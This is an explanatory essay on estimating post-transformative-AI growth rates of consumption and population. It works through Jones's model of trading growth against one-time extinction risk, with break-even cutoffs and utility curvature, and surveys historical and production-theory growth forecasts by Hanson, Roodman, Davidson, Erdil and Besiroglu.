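# Estimating economic and population growth after transformative AI, and using models when the estimates cannot be trusted

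## The unknown quantities and why decisions about AI seem to need them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to do most economically valuable work, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or larger. Some researchers think it could make people far richer but could also kill everyone, and a small number of economists have tried to work out how large a risk of extinction those riches would justify. Their models need numbers for a world that nobody has observed. Two of these numbers are the yearly growth rates of consumption per person (g_ai) and of population (n_ai) once transformative AI is in use.

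In March 2024 the pseudonymous blogger harsimony reworked one of these models in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*. Near the end, harsimony (2024) asked whether it is "silly to try to estimate things about the post-AI world" when those things are "fundamentally unknowable" and, in that case, "what good is a model that depends on them?"

The doubt matters because a decision about AI seems to require these numbers. Deploying a technology that might kill everyone is a gamble. People have a fair idea of what they could lose, since it includes the life they already lead, but they know much less about what they could gain. Accepting a 5% chance of extinction for slightly cheaper software seems absurd, but some people would at least consider it for an end to poverty and most disease. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) expresses this comparison in equations that use a growth rate to calculate a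 risk cutoff, the highest one-time extinction risk at which deploying AI is still better than doing without it. Jones, an economist at Stanford, concedes that the answer depends on "parameters that we cannot precisely quantify".

### What a growth rate does over forty years

Consumption per person is the value of the goods and services that an average person uses in a year, around $40,000 in the United States by Jones's figures. If it grows at a yearly rate g, it reaches (1 + g)^t times its starting level after t years and doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. The American economy has grown about 2% a year per person for 150 years. At that rate, consumption per person doubles every 35 years. The table compares that rate with three faster ones.

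| Yearly growth | Time to double | Multiple after 40 years | $40,000 a year becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 2.2 | $88,000 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 45 | $1.8 million |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 268 | $10.7 million |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 36,000 | $1.4 billion |

Raising the annual growth rate from 10% to 30% multiplies the result after 40 years by about 800. Small errors also compound. If the rate is 11% instead of 10%, people end up 44% richer after 40 years.

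Jones's own figure for 40 years of growth at 10% is a factor of 55, because growth in that model compounds continuously rather than once a year (e^(0.10 × 40) = e^4 ≈ 55). At 2%, both methods give about 2.2, but at 30%, annual compounding gives 36,000 and continuous compounding gives 163,000. According to notes on a talk by Jones at Markus Academy (2023), a lecture series at Princeton, the 55-fold rise is comparable to all the growth of the last 2,000 years. American GDP per person has risen only about 18-fold since 1870.

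The bottom row of the table falls within what economists call explosive growth, which means world output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. But world output and consumption per person can grow at different rates. If output grew by 30% in a year and the population by 25%, the average person would be only 4% richer. A forecast of explosive growth is therefore not enough to determine g_ai without an estimate of n_ai.

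Current forecasts also disagree about output. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) note that published estimates of AI's future effect on productivity span orders of magnitude. In the mildest of their three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In the most extreme, GDP grows by 15% a year. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so today's statistics are a poor guide to which of them is coming true. AI's muted effect on employment so far is equally consistent with a world in which AI changes little and with the first years of an upheaval.

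### The ideas behind the models

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed, adopted the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It found that most people who encountered the definition underestimated how large a change it meant. To correct this, Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. It shows a much larger shift after the Industrial Revolution than any produced by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets the threshold at productivity growth of at least three to five times historical averages, as reported by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If growth in consumption per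 person increased by the same factor, it would rise from its 2% trend to 6 to 10%, so AI could meet this definition while growth remained far from explosive.

Existential risk is the probability of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe. The models consider only extinction. In the version of Jones's model that yields a cutoff, society faces this risk from AI only once, when it adopts the technology.

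How much the survivors gain depends on utility curvature, which modellers write as gamma (γ). It measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra $1,000 changes the life of someone who lives on $2,000 a year and goes unnoticed by a millionaire, and a higher gamma means that the value fades faster. For any gamma other than 1, the standard formula for the value of a year lived at consumption c is

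u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

where ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. Suppose that gamma is 2 and that today's consumption is 1. The formula becomes ū − 1/c. A first doubling of consumption then adds 1/2 to the value of a year, the next doubling adds 1/4, the one after that 1/8, and all the doublings that could ever follow bring the total to 1 and no higher. Infinite wealth has finite value. On this scale, 40 years of growth at 2% collect about 55% of everything that riches could ever add, and 40 years at 10% collect about 98%. Growth at 30% can add only the last 2%, even though it makes people 800 times richer than growth at 10% does.

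When gamma is exactly 1, the formula becomes a logarithm. Every doubling then adds the same amount, and the total has no ceiling. So the importance of estimating g_ai precisely depends partly on gamma, which describes human preferences rather than AI.

The discount rate, rho (ρ), is the yearly rate at which a model reduces the weight of future welfare. At 1% a year, a good year of life a century from now counts for about 37% as much as the same year lived today, and at 3% it counts for about 5%. This reduction is in addition to curvature, which already allows for the greater wealth of later generations. Economists routinely discount welfare this way, but many philosophers object to valuing people less because they live later.

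By contrast, steady population growth has the same effect as a lower discount rate, as Jones points out, because each future year holds more people whose welfare counts. With a discount rate of 2% and population growth of 1%, the combined weight of everyone alive shrinks by only about 1% a year. If the population grew faster than the discount rate, that weight would rise forever and the sum of future welfare would have no finite value. A modest change in n_ai can therefore matter a great deal.

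World population growth is births minus deaths. The French demographic institute INED's *All countries*, a table of United Nations projections, gives 16.0 births and 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people in 2026. The difference is 8.3 per 1,000, or 0.83%, which would add about 69 million people to a population of 8.3 billion in a year and double it in about 84 years if that rate continued. A region's growth rate also includes net migration, as Our World in Data's *World population growth* (2024) explains. Europe has 3.1 more deaths than births per 1,000 people, but its population shrinks by only 1.4 per 1,000 because net migration offsets the rest of the loss.

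No such table includes digital minds, such as AI systems or emulated brains that might have welfare of their own. Harsimony raised both possibilities as reasons to let AI change the birth rate, which Jones had held fixed. If such minds count as people, a "birth" may just mean copying a file, and demographic records offer little evidence of how often that would happen.

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

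People have good tools for dealing with much of the uncertainty about the future. An insurer that covers 100,000 houses against fire cannot predict which of them will burn, but it can estimate from past records roughly how many will and set the premium accordingly. The insurer faces a risk with known odds, but no such records exist for economies after transformative AI.

Policy analysts have a name for the harder situation. In RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction by the American research organisation, deep uncertainty exists when experts or the people with a stake in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of these:

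- the right model of how the main forces in a system relate to one another
- the probabilities of the important variables
- how to weigh the possible outcomes against each other

Any one of them is enough, and the choice about AI involves all of them. Economists disagree over whether AI will raise incomes gradually, as earlier technologies did, or remove the limits that a finite supply of human researchers puts on growth. Korinek and colleagues decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios. The disagreement about values goes beyond the status of digital minds to include how bad extinction would be, which better growth forecasts would not settle. Jones's model treats the certain death of 10% of people as exactly as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same odds either way. Jones acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse, and that a model reflecting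 this view could produce lower cutoffs.

Disagreement about a model and ignorance of the numbers in it call for different remedies. Suppose a traveller estimates the length of a drive to the airport by dividing the distance by the speed. Traffic makes the speed uncertain, so the traveller tries 40 kilometres an hour, then 80, and leaves early enough for the slower case. This is parameter uncertainty, in which the equation is right but a number in it is unknown. Now suppose the route includes a ferry that sails every two hours. The length of the trip depends on the timetable, so dividing distance by speed gives the wrong answer however carefully the traveller estimates the speed. This is structural uncertainty, and trying more speeds does not reveal it because the equation leaves out the ferry.

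Both kinds appear in the growth models. Whether g_ai is 10% or 30% is a question about a parameter, but whether growth after AI would be constant at all is a question about structure, and the $1.4 billion in the table is some reason to think it might not be. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits some of the feedback by which automated research speeds up further automation, so it cannot produce a singularity, in which growth keeps accelerating until consumption becomes infinite within a finite time. Other economists have written models that can. A user could try every parameter setting in the Korinek model without seeing a singularity, and would learn nothing about whether one is possible.

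### Three answers to the question

Some people think the quantities can be bounded, because history, economic theory and physics rule out enough values to leave a usable range. A commenter on the original posting of *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* disagreed that the quantities are unknowable and sketched a path in which growth accelerates early, the economy comes to double every year or so, and growth stops much later, once civilisation has settled all the space it can reach.

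Others hold that nobody can bound these quantities, so models built on them are worthless or misleading. On this view, a precise risk cutoff is still a guess, and it does harm when readers mistake it for a finding.

Harsimony's own reply was that the numbers are out of reach, but that models still help people compare approaches concretely, discard those that are too sensitive to their inputs, and find out which unknowns matter. Korinek and colleagues similarly defend their scenarios as a way to compare the consequences of different assumptions. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek grant that the timing and feasibility of transformative AI are very uncertain, but still ask economists to assume that it exists and reason from there. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, the 2003 RAND book behind much of the work on deep uncertainty,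 Lempert, Popper and Bankes had already proposed asking which actions today would serve people's long-term interests across many possible futures, instead of asking what the future will bring.

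## Writing the decision down: growth against extinction risk

The model Harsimony doubted uses g_ai and n_ai to weigh faster growth against the risk of extinction. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides by Jones (2025), calls this choice "The Oppenheimer Question", after the physicist who led the building of the first atomic bombs. If nothing goes wrong, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but there is a small, one-time chance that it kills everyone. The question is whether a 1% or a 10% risk would be acceptable in exchange for that growth.

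In the 2023 working paper's simple version of the decision, society chooses how long to run AI, while in the richer version it chooses only whether to adopt AI.

### How long to run AI

Suppose that society can switch AI on for T years. While AI is on, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, and each year carries a probability δ (delta) that everyone dies. The survivors end up with consumption

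c = c₀ e^(gT),

where c₀ is consumption today, and the probability of surviving is e^(−δT). To keep the algebra short, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. People gamble on the day of the decision, and if they live they consume c for ever.

Expected welfare is the chance of survival times the value of the future that the survivors get:

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀ e^(gT)).

N is the number of people, and u(c) is the value of a year lived at consumption c. Dividing by the discount rate ρ adds up the value of identical years continuing forever, with each year counting slightly less than the one before. At a discount rate of 2%, the total is 50 times the value of the first year.

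Running AI for one more year destroys everything with probability δ, which costs each person δ × u(c) for every year of the future. It also makes the survivors richer by a fraction g. That gain is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one extra unit of consumption. N and ρ multiply the cost and the benefit equally, so they cancel. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

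u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side, which Jones writes as v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the right side is 10, so the planner runs AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. The planner eventually stops because v(c) rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra consumption. If v(c) stayed constant, the planner would run AI either forever or not at all.

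### What a year of life is worth

To apply the rule, Jones needs the value of a year of life today. It comes from the "value of a statistical life", which regulators use to decide how much to spend on safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American government agencies routinely use values about that size, as Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so each year is worth about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

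This figure determines ū, the constant in the utility formula that makes life better than death. With today's consumption set to 1, logarithmic utility (a gamma of 1) gives v(c) = ū + ln c, so ū must be 6. A gamma of 2 gives v(c) = ūc − 1, so ū must be 7.

In the logarithmic case, v(c) has to rise from 6 to 10, so ln c has to reach 4. Consumption is then e^4, or about 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% yearly risk is e^(−0.4), about 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the planner never switches AI on.

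Jones describes the 1% and 2% as "completely made up". The decision depends heavily on them, although it changes gradually between the two cases. At a yearly risk of 1.5%, the same formula has the planner run AI for just under seven years, with a total risk of 9.5%. The running time falls to zero at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. At 0.5%, the planner runs AI for 140 years and accepts a total risk of about 50%. Oddly, the safer technology leads to a higher total risk because the planner runs it for so much longer.

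A gamma of 2 makes the planner far more cautious. The stopping rule becomes 7c − 1 = 10, so the planner stops once consumption has risen by only 57%. That takes four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

Even the observable inputs are somewhat uncertain. In the 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones keeps the $10 million but puts American consumption per person at $56,000, the 2023 figure. Spreading the $10 million over the same 40 years then makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption instead of 6. With logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 2%, the planner would now run AI for about five years and accept a total risk of 10%, instead of not running it at all.

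### Welfare over the whole future

Nobody can use the simple version without a number for δ. The richer version avoids that requirement, and it also follows population and consumption through time. Jones defines welfare as

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) N_t u(c_t) dt, summed from today (t = 0) to infinity.

Here c_t is consumption per person t years from now, and u(c_t) is the value of a year lived at that level of consumption. Multiplying by N_t, the number of people alive then, gives the population's total welfare in that year. The factor e^(−ρt) discounts welfare in year t at rate ρ, and the integral adds up all the years.

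Consumption grows at a constant rate g, so c_t = c₀ e^(gt). Population grows at a constant rate n, so N_t = N₀ e^(nt), where n is the birth rate minus the death rate. If society adopts AI, g becomes g_ai and n becomes n_ai. Because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, n_ai differs from n only if AI lowers the death rate.

With constant rates, the integral has an exact solution:

U = N₀ū / (ρ − n) + [N₀c₀^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)] × 1 / (ρ − n + (γ − 1)g).

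Setting today's population and consumption to 1 and gamma to 2 shortens it to

U = ū / (ρ − n) − 1 / (ρ − n + g).

The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone were infinitely rich from the first day. The second is the value lost because their consumption is finite. Faster consumption growth can shrink this loss but cannot raise the first term. Faster population growth raises the first term, which increases without limit as n approaches ρ.

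Adopting AI carries a one-time probability that everyone dies immediately. Jones calls this δ as well, although it is now a single risk and no longer a yearly one. Death counts as zero, so the expected welfare of adopting AI is (1 − δ) × U(with AI). Adoption is worthwhile as long as this exceeds U(without AI). The two are equal at the risk cutoff, which Jones writes as δ*:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

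### One case by hand

In the baseline, Jones assumes that consumption grows 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, and that 1% of people die each year in both cases. The discount rate minus the birth rate is also 1%, so adding the death rate makes ρ − n equal to 2%. Jones doesn't set the discount and birth rates separately because only their difference enters the formula.

| | Without AI | With AI |
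|---|---|---|
| Growth of consumption per person (g) | 2% | 10% |
| Discount rate minus population growth (ρ − n) | 2% | 2% |
| Value if everyone were infinitely rich, 7 / (ρ − n) | 350 | 350 |
| Shortfall, 1 / (ρ − n + g) | 25 | 8.3 |
| Welfare (U) | 325 | 341.7 |

The cutoff is a one-time extinction risk of 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Adopting AI is worth 0.97 × 341.7 = 331 at a 3% risk, which is more than 325, but only 308 at a 10% risk.

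The result is easier to picture in years of life. A year at today's American standard of living scores 7 − 1 = 6 on this scale, so the future without AI is worth about 54 such years for each person now alive, counting the descendants who will share it. AI adds a little under 3 years. Risking the 54 years for that gain makes sense only if the gain is at least 19.5 times as likely as the loss.

Even infinite consumption from the first day would raise welfare only to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1%. Jones made the point more loosely in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a May 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, saying that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity".

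The 4.9% comes from the November 2023 working paper. Jones has since quoted lower figures, with 4% in the SIEPR article and "2% or less" for a gamma of 2 or 3 in the October 2025 slides. A revision of the richer version probably explains at least part of the difference. Houlden's plain-language account, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), describes a form in which people discount their own future at one rate and the planner discounts the welfare of later generations at another. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final paper, Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024), later that year.

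### Solving for the acceptable risk

Jones solves for the risk at which the decision flips, so the cutoff formula contains no estimate of how dangerous AI is. To use the result, one need only judge whether the true risk is above or below the cutoff. This is break-even analysis. Suppose a yearly rail pass costs $600 and a single trip costs $12. A traveller who cannot predict next year's trips can still work out that the pass breaks even at 50. Someone who commutes every day or travels only at Christmas can then decide whether to buy it without a forecast.

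Harsimony thought this was the right thing to calculate because it yields a rule of the form "above risk X, stop". It also narrows the argument, because someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% and someone who puts it at 60% should both refuse AI under the baseline assumptions, even though they have very different beliefs about it.

The method helps less when experts' estimates of the risk are close to the cutoff. Jones cites a survey by Grace and colleagues (2024) of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk really is 5%, which is almost exactly the baseline cutoff, the choice hardly matters in this model, since adopting AI is worth 324.6 and refusing it 325. The loss is much larger if people adopt AI believing the risk is 5% when it is really 30%.

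The break-even cutoff also still depends on other unknowns, namely g_ai, gamma and AI's effect on death rates. If AI halved mortality, for example, the baseline cutoff would rise to 29%, and someone who expected a 10% risk would have to switch from refusing AI to adopting it.

But the same equation can be solved for the growth rate instead. Suppose someone accepts the other baseline inputs and puts the one-time risk at 3%. Setting 0.97 × U(with AI) equal to 325 and solving for g_ai gives a break-even growth rate of 4.7% a year. That person doesn't need to know whether AI will bring growth of 10% or 30%, because either is enough. Growth has to exceed only 2.6% if the risk is 1%, but 21% if the risk is 6%. If the risk is above 7.1%, no rate of growth is enough. This partly answers harsimony's doubt, because a growth rate that is far too uncertain to forecast can still be clearly above or below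 the threshold.

Jones points out early in the working paper that the worlds in which AI transforms living standards are also the ones in which it seems most likely to be dangerous. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will bring 30% growth probably has reason to raise their estimate of extinction risk too. Holding the risk at 3% while assuming higher growth rates would then make AI look better than it is.

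### Choices that come before the numbers

Some of the answer comes from choices Jones makes before entering any numbers, such as valuing death at zero. Jones calls this a free normalisation because shifting the values of life and death by the same amount would not change the result. The value of life relative to death does matter, though, and Jones fits it to the average American. With a gamma of 2, the value of a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to the American average. This value turns negative when consumption falls below a seventh of that average, or about $5,700 a year. Much of the world lives on less than that and does not consider life worse than death. The formula may work for Americans who are getting richer, but it is a poor way to evaluate the gamble for the world's poor.

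Jones also assumes that a single planner decides for everyone and that everyone consumes the same amount. Harsimony calls the idea that society could decide collectively "a big if". People with different levels of consumption would also choose differently. In the simple version with a gamma of 2, the average American values a year of life at 6 times their yearly consumption, while someone who consumes half as much values it at 2.5 times theirs. At a yearly risk of 2%, where the stopping point is a ratio of 5, the poorer person would run AI and the average American would refuse.

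Jones argues that, in general, the poor should be more willing than the rich to take such gambles. People who build AI may also be more willing to take them than the public is. Jones told SIEPR that entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person, and adds in the 2025 slides that competing AI laboratories do not bear all the risks they impose on others.

The planner maximises total welfare, and so counts a larger population as a benefit and the loss of future generations as a harm. Someone who cared only about people already alive would leave out births, so n_ai would matter only through death rates, and the decision would not depend on whether new digital minds count.

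The richer version assumes that AI poses an extinction risk on only one day, and that neither the survivors nor a world without AI face any other extinction risk. Houlden notes that a constant yearly risk from other sources would act like a higher discount rate, because it would make humanity less likely to reach each later year. Repeated risks from AI are harder to include in the model. Harsimony wondered what would happen to a society that applied these cutoffs at several turning points. If it accepted a 4.9% risk five times, its chance of extinction would be 22%.

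The planner must also choose between adopting AI now, permanently, and never adopting it. Jones concedes that waiting may be better while the risk can still fall, and that the calculation applies once it can fall no further. The simple version makes the choice even starker by assuming that the economy does not grow at all when AI is off. When Houlden allowed 2% growth without AI and spread the risk over time, the optimal length of time to run AI in a nearly logarithmic case fell from 37 years to 15.

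Neither version lets society spend money to make AI safer. In the 2025 paper, however, Jones assumes that AI is coming and solves for the best safety budget. If the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, and spending could in principle remove half of it, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year. When Jones varied the inputs at random over wide ranges, the best budget averaged more than 8% of GDP, even with no weight on future generations.

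### What Jones uses the model for

The stated purpose of Jones's working paper is to study how the answer to "Should we shut down A.I.?" depends on how an economist sets up the problem. Jones does not offer 4.9% as a safety standard. He told SIEPR that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions, and that nobody can quantify how likely AI is to bring a new age of prosperity or to kill everyone. He also sets aside how anyone would enforce a decision to stop.

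The 10% growth rate is also an assumption, which Jones chose to give AI the benefit of the doubt. In the kind of growth model Jones has in mind, where new ideas come from researchers, reaching 10% would require the research workforce to grow at least five times as fast as it does now.

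## Estimating economic growth from history and from production theory

Jones assumed a growth rate of 10%, but other researchers have tried to derive one, mostly in one of two ways. Some extrapolate from past growth, which has sped up at least twice. Others use economists' equations for production to work out what would happen if machines could do people's work. The estimates range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to an economy that doubles every two weeks.

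### Growth as a series of jumps

Direct estimates of world output go back only a century or two. For earlier times, the economic historian Brad De Long inferred output from population estimates, since consumption per person stayed roughly constant for most of history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) replaced the oldest of De Long's figures with newer ones that draw on genetic evidence. The resulting series, in a 2000 revision of the paper, has 54 data points covering two million years.

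Hanson described this record as a sequence of growth modes, each with a constant growth rate. A new mode begins as a tiny part of the economy and grows faster than the rest until it makes up most of the economy. Hanson's preferred version has three modes.

| Mode | Time to double | Became the largest part | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times faster |
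| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times faster |

The comparison for hunting is with the brains of the largest-brained animals, which doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared.

To forecast a fourth mode, Hanson assumed that the next jump would be about as large as one of these three. Dividing 6.3 years by each of them gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Even with the longest of these doubling times, world output would grow more than six-million-fold in a year. The date is much less clear. If a mode ends once it has enlarged the economy by as much as an earlier mode did, the fourth would begin in 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on which earlier mode is used. Another way of counting the doublings gives 2067, 2075 and 2120.

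Hanson also tried a simpler model that adds four growth modes together. It fits the same 54 data points almost equally well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but its estimates for the next regime are very different from the first model's, with a doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. A doubling time of 4 years means growth of about 19% a year, while 0.05 years means growth by a factor of about a million in a year.

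To test both models, Hanson refitted them to the data up to 1900. The simpler one forecast that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred one forecast only 22-fold, mainly because it put the arrival of the industrial mode 40 years too late. The preferred model has since overestimated growth. Its formula implies that the world economy would be growing by about 5.5% a year in 2020, but actual growth over the previous two decades was under 4%. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.

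### Growth as one accelerating curve

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, treats the same history as one continuous acceleration. Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, built a series of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. It combines population estimates with the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for income per person, and assumes an income of $400 a year at the start. Without its random shocks and a small term for depreciation, Roodman's equation is

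growth rate of output = s × y^B,

where y is world output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is constant. If B is above 0, a larger economy grows faster.

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. On this pattern, the next three doublings would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060.

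Roodman's own median date is 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and under the fitted model the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. The date is earlier than 2060 because Roodman fitted the curve to the whole record, and the curve implies faster recent growth than actually occurred. For output to reach infinity by 2047 under the equation, the world economy would have to have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, nearly twice the actual rate.

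Errors in the ancient data have little effect on the forecast. When Roodman scaled all the figures down or up by their estimated uncertainty, which is largest for the oldest, the median explosion date moved only to 2050 or 2043. Recent data matter more. The same method applied to figures that stop in 2000 gives a median of 2031, so 19 more years of data delayed the predicted explosion by 16 years. Output exceeded the model's predictions during the Industrial Revolution but has fallen further below them at each observation since 1960. In a more accessible account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman countered that earlier slowdowns had each ended in a burst of innovation, and that nobody can be sure this one is different.

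Another difficulty is that models like Jones's need the growth rate of consumption per person, but for most of history world output grew because there were more people. When Roodman fitted the equation to output per person, the median simulated economy became infinitely rich by 6600 BC. The good fit for total output is therefore weak evidence about g_ai.

Roodman does not expect infinite output either, because the energy available from the sun and the Earth's interior limits what an economy on Earth can produce. When Roodman added a natural resource that production uses up, the simulated economy accelerated for a time and then collapsed to zero. Roodman concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could either accelerate or collapse.

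### Too few past regimes

Hanson's jumps and Roodman's curve both depend on very few events. Hanson's 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* attributes past changes in the growth rate to at most five causes. A forecaster who extrapolates from past human growth regimes has two transitions to work with, farming and industry, and Hanson gets a third only by including the growth of animal brains. Two or three cases cannot show how much jumps vary in size or whether there will be another.

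Garfinkel's review of premodern growth, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), disputes the smooth curve, using radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions. In discussion of the review, Garfinkel suggested that growth within each era may have been irregular, below some rough ceiling. Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are over. But he also pointed out that jumps like Hanson's lead to much the same outcome as the curve. If a growth mode that doubles output every few days can give way to a faster one, the faster one could arrive within days.

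Growth estimates also depend heavily on the period chosen. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, notes that world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The second tenfold rise took a fraction of the time of the first, and extending the pattern gives 30% within a few decades. However, American income per person kept to its 2% growth trend through the introduction of electricity, antibiotics and computers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but has not made anyone 100 million times more productive.

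Some evidence even suggests that growth will slow. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If that continued, a growth rate of 2% would have fallen to 1% by the time productivity doubled. History is compatible with all of these paths, so choosing between them requires an explanation of why growth sped up and then stopped speeding up.

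### Labour that people can build

Economists usually write output as

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7,

where K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), L is labour and A is the level of technology. If a country doubles its capital but not its workforce, output rises by only 23%, because each new machine has fewer people to run it. If it doubles both, output doubles. If technology improves as well, output more than doubles.

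Davidson argues that output, population and ideas all rose together before about 1880. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output again. This loop explains the long acceleration in growth. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. More output no longer led to more workers, and growth settled at a steady rate.

AI could close the loop again. If machines can do everything that workers do, an economy can add labour by building it. Labour becomes another form of capital, and the equation shortens to Y = A × K^β. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, combine this with a standard equation for research:

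growth rate of A = a constant × A^(−φ) × I^λ.

I is spending on research. Lambda (λ) measures how strongly extra spending speeds up progress, and phi (φ) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. In the long run, the level of technology, A, rises in proportion to I^(λ/φ). Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, based on work on American productivity, so doubling research spending eventually raises the level of technology by only 25%.

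That is enough for growth to accelerate. Doubling the number of factories and AI workers should double their output, so β equals 1. Doubling both capital and research spending then multiplies output by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. This lets the economy more than double its investment in the next round, and each round of growth is larger than the last. Growth accelerates this way whenever β + λ/φ is above 1, so any β above 0.68 is enough. With a fixed human workforce, β is only 0.3 and the sum is 0.62, so each round is smaller than the one before and growth fades unless the number of workers rises.

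The condition shows that growth would accelerate but gives no rate. For that, Erdil and Besiroglu use a second model in which technology stands still and the economy simply builds AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI system that does one person's work is no more than

$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. From the price of computing hardware and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, they put the cost at about $15,000. A savings rate of 20% would then be enough, which is normal for a Western country. But if the cost were $50,000, people would have to save 46% of output. The $15,000 also assumes that AI software can match the brain's efficiency.

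According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives, but he also considered stagnation plausible. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They advised against much confidence in this figure, because it relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. Regulation and shortages of land and energy could also hold growth back.

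These probabilities date from 2021 and 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest, since much of the later work assumes very capable AI. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), finds that automating production alone, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically affect growth across a range of models. The main dispute is now about what happens while people still have to do some of the work.

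### What the last tasks do to output

Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a worker one hour. If software makes nine of them instant and free, the job takes one hour instead of ten. The worker can then finish ten times as many jobs, but further improvements to those nine steps cannot raise that number.

In a growth model, the elasticity of substitution, sigma (σ), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. A sigma of 0 means that it cannot do so at all. With a sigma of 0.5 and equally important tasks, total output is

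Y = 1 / (the average of 1/Y_i across all tasks),

where Y_i is the output of task i. Suppose that every task starts at 1, so Y is also 1. Now AI makes 90% of the tasks free and unlimited, while workers stay in the tasks they already do. The automated tasks contribute nothing to the average because 1 divided by infinity is 0. The other 10% contribute 0.1, and Y becomes 1/0.1, or 10. Output rises tenfold and no more.

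The growth rate depends on how long this takes. A tenfold rise is about 12% a year over 20 years and under 5% a year over 50 years. In either case, once AI has taken over the 90%, growth falls back to the pace at which people improve at the remaining 10%.

A temporary burst may be enough for Jones's purposes, though. Suppose the tenfold gain comes on top of ordinary growth of 2% a year. In the baseline case with a gamma of 2, the risk cutoff is 5.2% if the gain takes 20 years and 3.9% if it takes 50, compared with 4.9% for permanent growth of 10%. Most of the benefit comes from the first few doublings, so a later slowdown matters little.

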